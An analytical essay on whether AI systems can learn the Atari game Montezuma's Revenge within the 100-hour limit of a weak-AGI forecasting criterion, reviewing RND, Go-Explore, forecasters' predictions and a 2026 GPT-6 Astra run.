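Later rooms also require planning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that the first level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors shut, even though opening the easier doors would earn points immediately.

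### Why random play fails

A program trained by reinforcement learning starts with more or less random button presses and gradually favours the ones that came before its score rose. This works well if points come often. In Montezuma's Revenge, points can be hundreds of actions apart even for a perfect player, so the program has nothing to learn from most of the time. Researchers call this the problem of sparse rewards.

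A rough calculation shows how bad it is. Divide the route to the key into seven parts: three ladders, the rope, the platform, the skull and the key itself. Suppose a random player gets through each part one time in three and otherwise loses a life. The chance of reaching the key in one life is then:

(1/3)⁷ = 1/2,187

Programs usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. If each life lasts 100 actions, 2,187 lives take about four hours. This example uses made-up figures, but the result is close to what Burda and colleagues report for a random player, which finds the key once every few hundred thousand actions and leaves the first room once every few million. Ten more obstacles of the same difficulty would multiply the wait by 3¹⁰, from four hours to about 27 years.

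DQN, the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen in 2015, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. DQN estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

Rare rewards don't fully explain the score of zero, because a purely random player would probably have found the key about a hundred times in 926 hours. Burda and colleagues therefore doubt that the early programs failed only at exploring. The programs probably also failed to learn from their few successes. Later programs reached about 2,500 points without a special method of exploration, but Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, note that none finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames. That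 is nearly 102,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous play.

### Paying the program to find new places

In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues added a second reward, for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest way is to count how often the program has seen each screen and give a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the count. The bonus is 1 for a screen seen once and 0.1 for one seen 100 times. But the skull keeps moving, so almost no screen repeats exactly, and nearly every one would count as new.

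Their solution was to estimate the count. A statistical model assigns each screen a probability based on all the screens so far. If that probability is p before the model sees the screen and p′ just afterwards, the implied count, or pseudo-count, is:

N = p(1 − p′) ÷ (p′ − p)

If one more sighting raises the model's probability for a screen from 1% to 1.1%, the count N is about 10. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, N is about 99, because one more example hardly changes the model's estimate of something familiar. A screen can therefore have a high count even if that exact image has never appeared before.

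DQN with this bonus explored 15 rooms. Its best score was 6,600, and its average was 3,705 in the comparison by Ecoffet and colleagues. For the next two years, other exploration methods did about as well but no better.

### Learning from people who can already play

Some researchers avoided the exploration problem by showing the program how a person plays. One method, DQfD, added human games to DQN's training and scored 4,638. A larger version reached 29,384. Yusuf Aytar and colleagues rewarded their program for reaching the same situations as players in YouTube videos, and it scored 41,098.

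Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained a program using only one recording of a person playing the game. They started the program near the end of the recording, close to the next reward. Once it did as well as the person from there, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, repeating this until it could play from the beginning. The program scored up to 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

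These scores are weak evidence of an ability to explore, because a person had already found the way. Imitation was also easier than it looks, because an Atari game responds identically to identical button presses, so a program can succeed by memorising a sequence. Researchers now usually prevent this with "sticky actions", which give the emulator (the software that imitates the console) a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one the program chose. Burda and colleagues point out that the demonstration methods had not been tested with sticky actions.

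### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a simpler way to detect novelty, called Random Network Distillation (RND). It uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the program has visited. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

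RND's network predicts arbitrary numbers that are always the same for a given screen, rather than what will happen next in the game, because some game events remain unpredictable however often they occur. When Burda and colleagues tried predicting what would happen next, the program kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to know whether Joe would cross the boundary on the next step, so the prediction error, and with it the bonus, never went away. That version scored 400, while RND averaged 8,152.

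This was the first program to beat the average human score of 4,753 without demonstrations or access to the emulator's memory. Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, or about 9,100 hours. When the researchers withheld the game's points and gave only the bonus, programs still found more than half of the rooms, and 21 in one run.

They let one set of runs continue for 1.6 billion frames, using 32 copies of the game at once. One of these runs visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and had a best score of 17,500. That run took 7,400 hours of play, or more than ten months without a break. The 24 rooms are the total across the run's many games.

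RND rarely got past the first level because doing so required saving keys. The bonus works well for getting a program to try an unfamiliar object, but opening an easy door earns points immediately, while saving the key earns nothing until much later, so the program saved the keys it needed only by accident.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs thought that novelty bonuses had two faults, which they called detachment and derailment. Detachment happens because bonuses run out. Suppose a program explores half of one maze, then wanders into another and explores all of it. It has already used up the bonuses on the way back to the first maze, so nothing leads it to the unexplored half. Derailment happens because a program explores by adding random moves, which also spoil its attempts to get back to a distant place before it can explore from there.

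Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of places it has reached:

1. It shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 image in a few shades of grey, and treats screens that then look the same as one place.
2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
3. It returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game.
4. It takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
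5. It adds any new place to the archive, along with any better route to an old one.

This phase uses no neural network. Its success is less surprising given the earlier calculation. A random player who has to pass 17 obstacles in a single life, each with a one-in-three chance, needs about 129 million lives. If the player can save the game after each obstacle, they need three attempts per obstacle on average, or 51 in all.

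The first phase produces only a list of button presses, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. So in the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues turned on sticky actions and trained a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, using ten of Go-Explore's recordings instead of a person's.

The first phase finished level one in 57 of 100 runs, after an average of 640 million frames (about 3,000 hours). Training the network took another 4.35 billion frames (about 20,000 hours). The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, nearly four times the previous record and above the human expert average of 34,900.

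Ecoffet and colleagues also tried a version that used what they call domain knowledge, with simple code that read Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he held from the screen. This version averaged 666,474, and its best game reached 18 million, while the human record was about 1.2 million. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in Nature in 2021), the average with domain knowledge rose to 1,731,645, while the average without it hardly changed, at 43,791.

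Scores that high are not good evidence of exploration. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, so a program that can clear the third can keep clearing levels until it runs out of lives. Go-Explore also found a bug that keeps Joe in the treasure room, where new jewels keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished level one, the highest-scoring route exploited the bug, and the researchers had to remove those routes before training. The weak question's criterion avoids this problem by counting rooms instead of points.

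### The objection to saved games

Uber announced the result under the title *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Other researchers objected that the program had changed the problem. Go-Explore could jump back to an earlier moment in the game, which nobody at a real Atari can do. It also explored a game that never varied, whereas earlier programs such as RND had trained with sticky actions throughout.

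Ecoffet and colleagues replied that whether a program should be allowed to save and reload the game depends on what problem the game represents. Engineers usually train robots in simulators, because learning on a real robot is slow and can break it. If they only need the trained robot to work reliably, they have no reason to avoid saving and reloading the simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues agreed that other problems, such as learning directly in the real world, don't allow this, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

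That is a good defence of Go-Explore as an engineering method. It is much weaker if the aim is to measure how quickly a machine learns, because a person would have to play through all the frames that reloading skips. Ecoffet and colleagues calculated that if Go-Explore had replayed its route every time, finishing level one would have taken 33 billion frames instead of 640 million. Playing 33 billion frames would take about 153,000 hours, or 17 years. With domain knowledge, Go-Explore would have needed 1.5 billion frames instead of 58 million.

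Their later paper answered the objection more directly, with a version of Go-Explore that trains a neural network to return to a chosen place by playing, without ever reloading a saved game. This version faces sticky actions from the start. It averaged 97,728 points after 12 billion frames, or about 55,600 hours, though it still used domain knowledge. According to UBC Computer Science's research summary, *Atari game* (2021), the method works without restoring earlier states but takes longer.

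### After Go-Explore

DeepMind's Agent57, also from 2020, beat the average human score on every game in the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. It learned a range of strategies, from cautious to highly exploratory, and a controller chose among them. Ecoffet and colleagues note that DeepMind tested it under easier conditions, in which the games were mostly predictable.

By 2024 some researchers, starting from RND, were using the game to study other weaknesses of neural networks. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the game because each new room looks different from the last, which tests whether a network can still learn late in training. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) compared programs trained from scratch with programs that had already learned part of the task. Neither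 was an attempt to learn the game within 100 hours.

### Rooms and hours

The limit is 100 hours of game time, or 21.6 million frames, however long the computer takes to play them. Go-Explore with domain knowledge finished level one in 54 minutes on a single 22-processor machine, but it played 267 hours of Montezuma's Revenge in that time.

The table leaves out programs that learned from demonstrations, because a person had done their exploring for them.

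| Program | Average score | Hours of play | All 24 rooms? | Under 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 | 926 | No | No |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,705 | – | No (15) | – |
| RND (2018), extended runs | 7,570 | 7,400 | Yes, in one run | No |
| Go-Explore (2019), without domain knowledge | 43,763 | 75,700 | Probably | No |
| Go-Explore (2019), with domain knowledge, first phase only | 148,220 | 2,800 | Almost certainly | No |
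| Go-Explore (2021), with domain knowledge, no saved games | 97,728 | 55,600 | Very likely | No |

None of these programs meets both conditions. The 75,700 hours include the network's training and all ten exploration runs that supplied its recordings. The less certain answers about rooms are inferences. For example, the first phase with domain knowledge found an average of 238 rooms while clearing about nine levels and starting a tenth, which suggests that it found nearly all of the 24 rooms on each level.

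Go-Explore came closest, at 267 hours, less than three times the limit. But that figure depends on saved games and on code written for this game, and those hours produced only a fixed list of button presses. Teaching a network to play reliably took another 4.59 billion frames, or about 21,000 hours.

People learn the game far faster than these programs. In DeepMind's DQN experiments, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then scored more than 4,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. DQN had scored nothing after 926 hours, and RND needed thousands of hours to do clearly better than the tester. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the tester already knew what keys and ladders were for. A score of 4,000 also doesn't mean that the tester had seen the whole level. But 100 hours is fifty times as much practice as the tester had, and a keen player could probably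 find all 24 rooms in that time.

### What forecasters expected

Metaculus users began forecasting the game well before the weak question existed. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. If competency means beating the average person, RND achieved it in October 2018, eight months before the estimated date.

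Forecasters did much worse on the record score. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), 35 forecasters predicted the best score without domain knowledge as of 14 February 2023. Their median was 1.084 million, their lower quartile was 137,400, and they gave a 39% chance of a score above 1.5 million. The actual score was 43,791, so their median was about 25 times the correct figure and even their lower quartile was about three times it.

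Ecoffet and colleagues had published the winning score in 2020, before the question opened, and it was the lowest answer on the question's scale. Forecasters were in effect predicting how far the record would rise in two years, and it did not rise.

The forecasters' optimism was understandable, because the record without demonstrations had risen from 3,705 to 43,763 between 2016 and 2019. Go-Explore had also scored 1.7 million with domain knowledge, so a forecaster only had to believe that somebody would soon match that score without such knowledge. Because the later levels repeat, a modest improvement in play could have raised the score from tens of thousands to millions.

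The most likely reason it didn't is that few people were trying. Once a program had beaten the human record, with or without domain knowledge, a higher score was no longer much of an achievement, and researchers had other problems to work on. The forecasters may have correctly judged what was possible but overestimated researchers' interest in doing it.

A similar Metaculus question, *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, was about the record 13 months earlier. Its median forecast was 80,950, and it resolved at the same score, rounded to 43,800. The forecast was much closer, but still almost twice the outcome. The two medians are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the record would rise thirteenfold in just over a year.

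Forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic about Atari games at least once. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when a program would beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In *Atari early*, AI Impacts judged in 2020 that this had probably happened, sooner than the researchers had expected. Many laboratories had been working towards that goal, but hardly anyone needed a higher score on Montezuma's Revenge.

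Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about speed of learning, as the game criterion is. Its limit of 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, is 200 times stricter than the weak question's. The median forecast has kept moving later, from 27 July 2025 with 58 forecasters to 28 February 2026 with 61 and then 29 April 2026 with 62.

All three dates are earlier than any median for the weak question since July 2025. Either these forecasters were more optimistic than those on the weak question, or they took "learn to play" to mean something easier than exploring all 24 rooms, or they expected one of the weak question's other three tests to take longer to pass.

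## Whether the game belongs in a test of general ability

The main argument for keeping Montezuma's Revenge in the weak question is that it is the only one of the four tests that requires a model to acquire a new skill by acting, and the only one that limits how much experience the model may use. A model can pass the other three, which cover common sense, school mathematics and small talk, without learning anything after its developers finish training it.

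Jacob Pfau, a Metaculus user, defended the game on 8 October 2020 in the comments on *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020). Another commenter had warned that Aguirre's criteria were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI. Pfau agreed, but called the game criterion "quite important" and thought that without it the question "would be far from AGI". He didn't explain why, though speed of learning is the obvious reason. At the time he was helping with Barnett's stricter question, which in its current form has no game test.

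The comparison with people is another reason to keep the game. DeepMind's professional tester learned it far faster than DQN, probably in large part because the tester already knew that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous. A 100-hour limit favors a system that can use such knowledge in an unfamiliar place, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. The game's late rewards also resemble those in ordinary work, where a new employee may wait weeks to learn whether a decision was good.

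### Programs that play and do nothing else

Mastering Montezuma's Revenge is not sufficient for general intelligence. RND, Go-Explore and Agent57 all beat the average human score at the game, but none of them could have answered an SAT question. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar point about DeepMind's MuZero, which plays 57 Atari games but could not generalise to a 58th.

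This mostly fails as a criticism of the weak question, because Aguirre never proposed using the game alone. The same system also has to pass a Turing test and a mathematics exam, and the "unified system" clause stops a developer from packaging a game program with a chatbot. Traders took the clause seriously. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 units of play money on "No", citing the game and the clause. Another thought machines had passed everything except the Turing test and the unification requirement. Someone replied that the game was "not solved to this degree", which was right, because the specialised programs had needed far more than 100 hours.

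On 6 January 2026, in a discussion of the post *AI risk timelines*, a commenter called fergusq objected that a developer could take one language model, such as GPT-5, and train it further on Winograd sentences, SAT problems and Montezuma's Revenge. That single network would count as unified because it could do all of these tasks, and it could even talk about its play, but it might still be no good at anything else. The post's author accepted this but replied that nobody seemed to be doing it.

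The example shows that four skills in one network don't guarantee a fifth. However, this model would have to learn the game in under 100 hours, which none of the specialised programs managed. It would also start from GPT-5, which already has broad abilities, so the label "weakly general" would be much less absurd for it than for Go-Explore.

### Models that prove theorems but don't play

By the middle of 2026 the game looked out of place for the opposite reason. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. She had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer she thought the prediction had failed, though the case looked more ambiguous when she examined it more closely. The weak question was still open. If a system can do research mathematics and still fall short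 of even *weak* generality because of an Atari game, the game may not be a necessary part of the test.

AI researchers had expected these abilities to arrive in a different order. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists predictions from a 2016 survey of researchers. They expected that by 2026 a machine could pick up a randomly chosen game and match a human beginner within ten minutes, and that by 2066 one could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Anyone who trusted those dates would have considered learning a game quickly a modest requirement compared with original mathematics.

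Defenders of the game can reply that a model can be brilliant at mathematics without having broad ability. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion was no reason to drop other tests of intelligence. If a model can't learn a game that people learn for fun, it lacks something people have. A definition that dropped every test models fail would also be very easy to meet.

How good that reply is depends on why the model fails. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an experiment with Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in early 2025 and that uses a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. The writer considers the weak question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and Agent57, and thinks that only engineering problems remain. (GPT-3 and Agent57 were two separate systems, so they could not have met the criteria together.)

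To test Operator's reasoning separately from its vision, the writer had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a simple platform game, about as complex in the abstract as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, with graphics that Operator could make out. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a badly explained grappling tool. It then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. It finished the game after about ten minutes, once the writer had told it to keep pressing the button.

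The writer concludes that Operator was probably smart enough to explore the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but that the graphics and the precise movements were far beyond it. The experiment supports the claim about graphics and movement better than the claim about exploration, because Operator needed several hints in a short game, and one of them was essentially the solution. Aguirre required the system to play from the screen image with the standard controls, so his test includes vision and control. But a blind mathematician would also fail it, and nobody would call her intelligence narrow. If a model fails only because it sees poorly, its failure is weak evidence about how well it learns.

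Aguirre described his tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but he cited no trial in which ordinary adults looked for all 24 rooms. The average human score doesn't show whether they could find them all, because it is measured in points, not rooms. If a third of adults gave up before the last room, the criterion would demand more than ordinary human generality.

### Ability or effort

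Some forecasters had the more practical worry that no laboratory would try to combine language and game playing in a single system. David Johnston, who had forecast on the weak question, described this as his main doubt in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). If the combination never became an exciting area of research, he thought, the question would resolve long after a focused effort could have succeeded. Then in May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, one network that handled both text and games, and Johnston moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

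Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus community should have changed its forecast earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. Both men may have been right, since forecasters learned little from Gato about what was possible but a good deal about what laboratories were willing to try.

A commenter on Manifold's *Will a single model achieve superhuman performance on all OpenAI gym environments* drew the same distinction. Gym is a collection of training environments that includes Montezuma's Revenge. The commenter guessed that a laboratory could train one model to beat people at everything in it, "but I don't think it would", and put the chance of anyone including every environment at perhaps 20%. The record score at Montezuma's Revenge stopped rising after 2020, which is consistent with people having stopped working on the game.

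Ethan Mollick brought the issue to a wider audience when he remarked on 14 February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. The following month, *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) quoted him as saying "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". The joke assumes that a lab could pass the test if it wanted to.

Smith's article considers that reading and a less comfortable one, that exploring and planning when rewards are rare may require a kind of intelligence that doesn't come automatically with language. Or laboratories may have left the game alone for technical, strategic or safety reasons. Safety is hard to believe as a reason for avoiding an Atari game, but the other explanations are plausible, and Mollick's remark doesn't help to choose between them.

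Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) didn't identify the game, and guessed that it was Breakout or Space Invaders. DQN had played both better than a professional tester by 2015, so either would have made the criterion far easier. The article also reports a 10 March post by Mollick, citing Stefan Schubert, that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. This can be true only of the months just before ChatGPT, after the community had reacted to Gato, because the median was still October 2042 in spring 2022 and was April 2028 in March 2026. Even so, the observation is striking, since language models had improved enormously in between. We would expect this if the game was hard for them, but also if hardly anyone was testing them on it.

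A lack of attempts can delay the answer by years. Suppose some system becomes able to learn the game, and in each following year there is a one-in-five chance that somebody runs a proper test. The chance that nobody has done so after three years is:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

Metaculus's rule for dating the answer partly fixes this problem, because a late test can still lead to an earlier date if the system and its capabilities were already public. But this works only if the company still offers the old model and the judges accept that a capability was public before anyone had demonstrated it.

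Developers advertise their scores on popular benchmarks and train their models with those benchmarks in mind, so a high score may reflect preparation. No company advertises a score at Montezuma's Revenge, so a general-purpose model that passes probably does so with abilities it can also use elsewhere. A pass on a neglected test is therefore stronger evidence of generality than a pass on a popular one, although the absence of a pass is weaker evidence of inability.

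The worry about effort was also more serious in 2022 than it is now. Johnston imagined a research team having to build a special system. Today anyone with a modest budget can connect a commercial model to an emulator, and people are arguing about whether a 2026 run by GPT-6 Astra met the criterion.

### Walkthroughs and practice on similar games

The game criterion limits the hours of play but not the training beforehand. In the January 2026 discussion, fergusq pointed out that a developer could train a model on very similar games and then give it less than 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge. A language model may not even need practice on similar games. Montezuma's Revenge is more than forty years old, and players have published maps and guides to it. The training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes some of these, so the model may be able to locate all 24 rooms before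 its first move.

Aguirre wrote the criterion in January 2020, when a program learning an Atari game usually started from nothing, so its hours of play were its total experience. A language model's total experience includes far more than its hours of play. Aguirre knew how to restrict preparation, since he originally limited the number of SAT exams in the training data, but he set no such limit for the game.

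The text requires the system to learn the game "based on just visual inputs and standard controls". A judge could read this more strictly, as excluding learning from a written guide, but the phrase more naturally describes how the system plays. Atari researchers used conditions like this to stop programs from reading Joe's position out of the emulator's memory.

It is fair to let a system prepare, because people come to the game with years of experience of ladders, and often of other video games. A person who reads a guide first still has to learn to play, since knowing that the key lies beyond the skull doesn't help with timing the jump. A system that can turn written instructions into skilled movement has a useful and fairly general ability, which Go-Explore and its predecessors lacked.

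But the game became famous as a test of whether programs could discover for themselves that a key was worth getting, and a model that has read the guide doesn't face this problem. This is the strongest objection to the game, because it removes the main reason for including it. The criterion was supposed to limit experience, but it limits only a small part of a language model's experience.

The criterion doesn't require testers to check how much a model depends on what it has read. They could do so by asking it to draw the map before it plays, or by moving the keys and rearranging the rooms. If the model explored the altered pyramid as quickly as the original, memorised guides would not explain its success.

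### Games that the system has never seen

Cotra has described an experiment that avoids most of these problems. Developers train a system to learn new video games, such as platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. They then give it a first-person shooter for the first time and see whether it plays decently after about an hour. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* turned this into a market. It required an AI to reach human-level play after an hour in a new type of game, before 2026. Three people who knew the game would decide unclear cases. During 2025, traders put the chance at 26%.

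That market requires success at only one new type of game, so a developer could try twenty and publicise the one that worked. It is also hard to find a type of game that a modern model has never come across, so somebody might have to invent one.

The blogger Scott Alexander created a Manifold market for 2028 that deals with the first weakness by requiring success more than half of the time. Programmers get days, not months, to connect the AI to a game. Without practice, the AI must play at least as well as an amateur who has had none either, so the starting standard may be very low. It can then take up to about ten times as long as the amateur to improve, so if a person reaches some standard in two hours, the AI has about twenty. Aguirre allows 100 hours, fifty times the practice that DeepMind's tester had, so Alexander's rule is considerably stricter.

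One trader on Alexander's market was surprised to see it below 50%, since several major laboratories were clearly working on video games. If so, testers can no longer rely on laboratories ignoring video games, and have to keep the test games secret so that models can't be prepared for them. Metaculus has asked when an AI agent will win Portal 2 on its first run (median May 2029) and when one will reach the main ending of The Talos Principle without being told the goal (median July 2036, from only seven forecasters). Both games are unsuitable for such a test because they are well known, more than a decade old, and anyone can read how to finish them.

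ARC-AGI-3 is the closest existing test, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on it are better evidence of quick learning than a pass at Montezuma's Revenge would be. However, its games are turn-based, so they don't test timing. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports ARC Prize's caution that the environments are also closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

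A question writer could go further without commissioning any games, because studios publish new ones every week. The question could require a system to play a random sample of 20 games released after its training ended, with a fixed number of hours for each, and to match human novices in at least 15. If results on different games are independent, a system able to learn only half of such games would pass about 2% of the time, compared with 50% if the test used a single game. A system able to learn nine in ten would pass about 99% of the time. Most new games belong to familiar types, so this test would require less generalization than Cotra had in mind.

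Such a test would also be harder to forecast. Anyone can load Montezuma's Revenge, count the rooms and look up how long earlier programs took, but nobody in 2027 can know how difficult a game released in 2035 will be. Metaculus would need a new question for the test, because adding it to the weak question would change the event that some 1,700 people have already forecast.

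## Whether a language model has now met the game criterion

In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, posted a video of GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. That is much further than the weak question requires, since a system only has to explore the 24 rooms of a single level. But Krug wasn't sure that the run met all the conditions of the game criterion. His doubt is reasonable, because a system can play very well and still break one of them.

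### What language models had managed before

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on Montezuma's Revenge and six other Atari games with rare rewards. At each step the model was given four recent frames and a list of the available actions, but not the rules, and chose one action. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, against a human average of 4,753. It correctly identified that it had to get the key, but kept mistiming the jumps, which the paper calls the "knowing–doing gap". It did much better in Freeway, where the player mainly has to keep moving up across a road, scoring 21 against a human average of 29.6.

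GPT-4o had no practice, so its score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, also scored zero after 250,000 steps of training and only 50 after 2.5 million.

The trial of OpenAI's Operator used a simplified substitute for Montezuma's Revenge, which Operator finished after several hints. A draft by koratkar (2025) dates the trial to January 2025. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar concluded that the criterion was "now satisfied per its original intention". That goes too far, because Operator needed so much help with an easier game.

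*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. The emulator paused while a model chose up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second, and each run lasted 30 seconds of play. Even with unlimited time to look at the screen, models often misjudged which way an object was moving. Some that received a full transcript of the session repeated old sequences of actions whatever the new frames showed. Programs trained by reinforcement learning to play a single game came first on 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could include one.

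These results are weak evidence about Krug's run, because Fu and colleagues left out Montezuma's Revenge, avoided games with feedback too sparse to learn from in a short clip, and did not test Astra. But if Astra can time the jumps well enough to reach level 3, the results suggest that it is much better than the models of early 2026. An improvement of that size is believable, since Astra made a similar gain on ARC-AGI-3.

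Astra also finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in the same month. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, connected the model to the game through software that pauses it while the model generates its next inputs. Astra received screenshots and data on the character's position, then sent a sequence of inputs, which the software carried out before pausing again. The run took 3,336 calls to this software and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark, but it is still good evidence that a general-purpose model can get through a long game. However, a similar set-up would break at least one of Aguirre's conditions for Montezuma's Revenge.

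### Visual input and standard controls

Supplying position data would break the condition that the system must learn the game from "just visual inputs". The data comes from the game's memory, whereas a player looking at the screen has to estimate positions. Having exact positions helps a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where a jump that starts slightly too late kills Joe. The run satisfies this condition if Krug's software sent only screenshots, but it fails the criterion if the software supplied coordinates or room numbers, however good the play.

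Written messages are harder to classify. Any language model needs some text specifying which buttons it can press, and Sasso and colleagues supplied little else. Fu and colleagues also explained each game's rules and told the model in words when it had scored or lost a life. In Breakout, some models failed to notice that they had lost the ball and had to serve a new one, and the game stalled until they received a message about it. A strict judge would disallow such messages, but a lenient one would probably allow them because a person can see the same information on the screen.

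*TextAtari* (2025) replaces the screen with a written description. A model that succeeded using that description would clearly not meet the criterion.

The standard controls are a joystick and one button, which give 18 possible actions. A model may send these as a list, because the game receives the same signals as it would from a person. A command such as "walk to the ladder" would be different if separate code worked out the individual movements. Reloading a saved game after a mistake would also be different, and this was the main objection to Go-Explore. Krug's video alone cannot show whether the model reloaded, because a video edited to remove the pauses could look the same either way.

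### Whether the clock stops when the game does

Aguirre allows "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". Language models are too slow to play Atari games live. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich et al., 2024) reports that models took two to seven seconds to respond. The console draws 120 to 420 frames in that time, and Joe would hit the skull before the model decided to jump. Testers therefore pause the game while the model responds.

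If the clock counts game frames, a paused game costs nothing. If it counts elapsed time, thinking uses up the hours too. The recordings of the Portal run last about 24 hours, but CozyBlaze's edited video, without the pauses, lasts about two. At that ratio of 12 to 1:

100 elapsed hours ÷ 12 ≈ 8 hours 20 minutes of play

A full 100 hours of play would take 50 days and cost nearly $29,000 at the same rate.

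The ratio could be worse for Montezuma's Revenge, which requires finer timing. In the Portal run, each call took about 26 seconds on average and covered roughly two seconds of play. If each call covered only one second, the most that Fu and colleagues allowed, 100 elapsed hours would include about 3 hours 50 minutes of play, still nearly twice as long as DeepMind's professional tester practised.

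Counting frames fits the text better than counting elapsed time. Aguirre wrote "the equivalent of" because researchers in 2020 ran emulators much faster than a real Atari, so someone had to convert their frames into hours. If elapsed time were used instead, Go-Explore's 267 hours of play would count as only 54 minutes, and a developer could meet the limit just by buying more processors. Pausing isn't new either, since Atari emulators used for research normally wait for the program's next action. Nobody objected when DQN played this way, because it needed only a fraction of a second to choose.

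A better objection to pausing is that it makes the game easier. The Atari 2600 has no pause button, so a person has to judge the jump while the skull is moving. A judge could take "real-time play" to mean that the game must keep running, so even a ten-minute run with pauses would fail. I don't expect that reading to prevail, because the sentence limits how much experience a system may have and sets no requirement for reaction speed. But the reading isn't unreasonable, and nobody with authority over the question seems to have ruled it out.

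Krug's run could meet the limit whether it is measured in frames or elapsed time, because playing three levels probably takes much less than eight hours of game time. The number of attempts before the one in the video matters more than the choice of measure. If Astra kept notes from those attempts, their hours count as practice. If it kept nothing, it didn't learn from them, but one success in fifty attempts would be weaker evidence that it can play the game than one success in two.

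A ruling on whether pauses for thinking count toward the time limit would matter far more for the Metaculus question, which asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes. If they counted, a system working at the pace of the Portal run would get only two and a half minutes of play.

### Finishing a level without seeing every room

A player finishes a level by reaching the treasure room and doesn't have to visit every other room. The Commodore 64 guide in TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge* likewise describes the aim as getting from the top of each pyramid to a treasure room at the bottom. TASVideos collects playthroughs that people build with emulator tools, usually to finish a game as fast as possible.

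In the Atari version, the first level has two more doors than keys, so a player who finishes it leaves at least two doors shut. The player may still have visited every room, because a room behind a shut door may have another entrance. But the game doesn't require players to visit every side room, and a model trying to reach the next level has little reason to do so.

Players can sometimes skip far more. In a TASVideos run of the Master System version, a bug lets Joe climb through the air and miss most of each temple, yet the player still reaches the eleventh stage. The Atari version may not have this bug, but the run shows that the level number can be a poor measure of how much a player has explored.

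Reaching level 3 is therefore not enough for Krug's run to meet the "all 24 rooms" condition, and someone would have to count the rooms Astra visited. The visits probably don't all have to happen in one game, since the criterion limits total play and researchers counted RND's 24 rooms across many games. It is less clear whether Astra could make up for missing a room on level 1 by entering the matching room on level 2, though "all 24 rooms" fits a single level better.

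A model that can clear two levels and play through a third could very likely find the remaining rooms if asked to, so there is good reason to expect Astra to pass a proper test. But likely ability is not enough to satisfy the question, which requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the system's developers.

### What it means to learn the game

On a loose reading of "learn", a system has learned Montezuma's Revenge if it can play the game after less than 100 hours of practice, wherever its knowledge came from. A strict reading also requires that the knowledge come from playing. The difference matters for Astra because it has probably read maps and walkthroughs.

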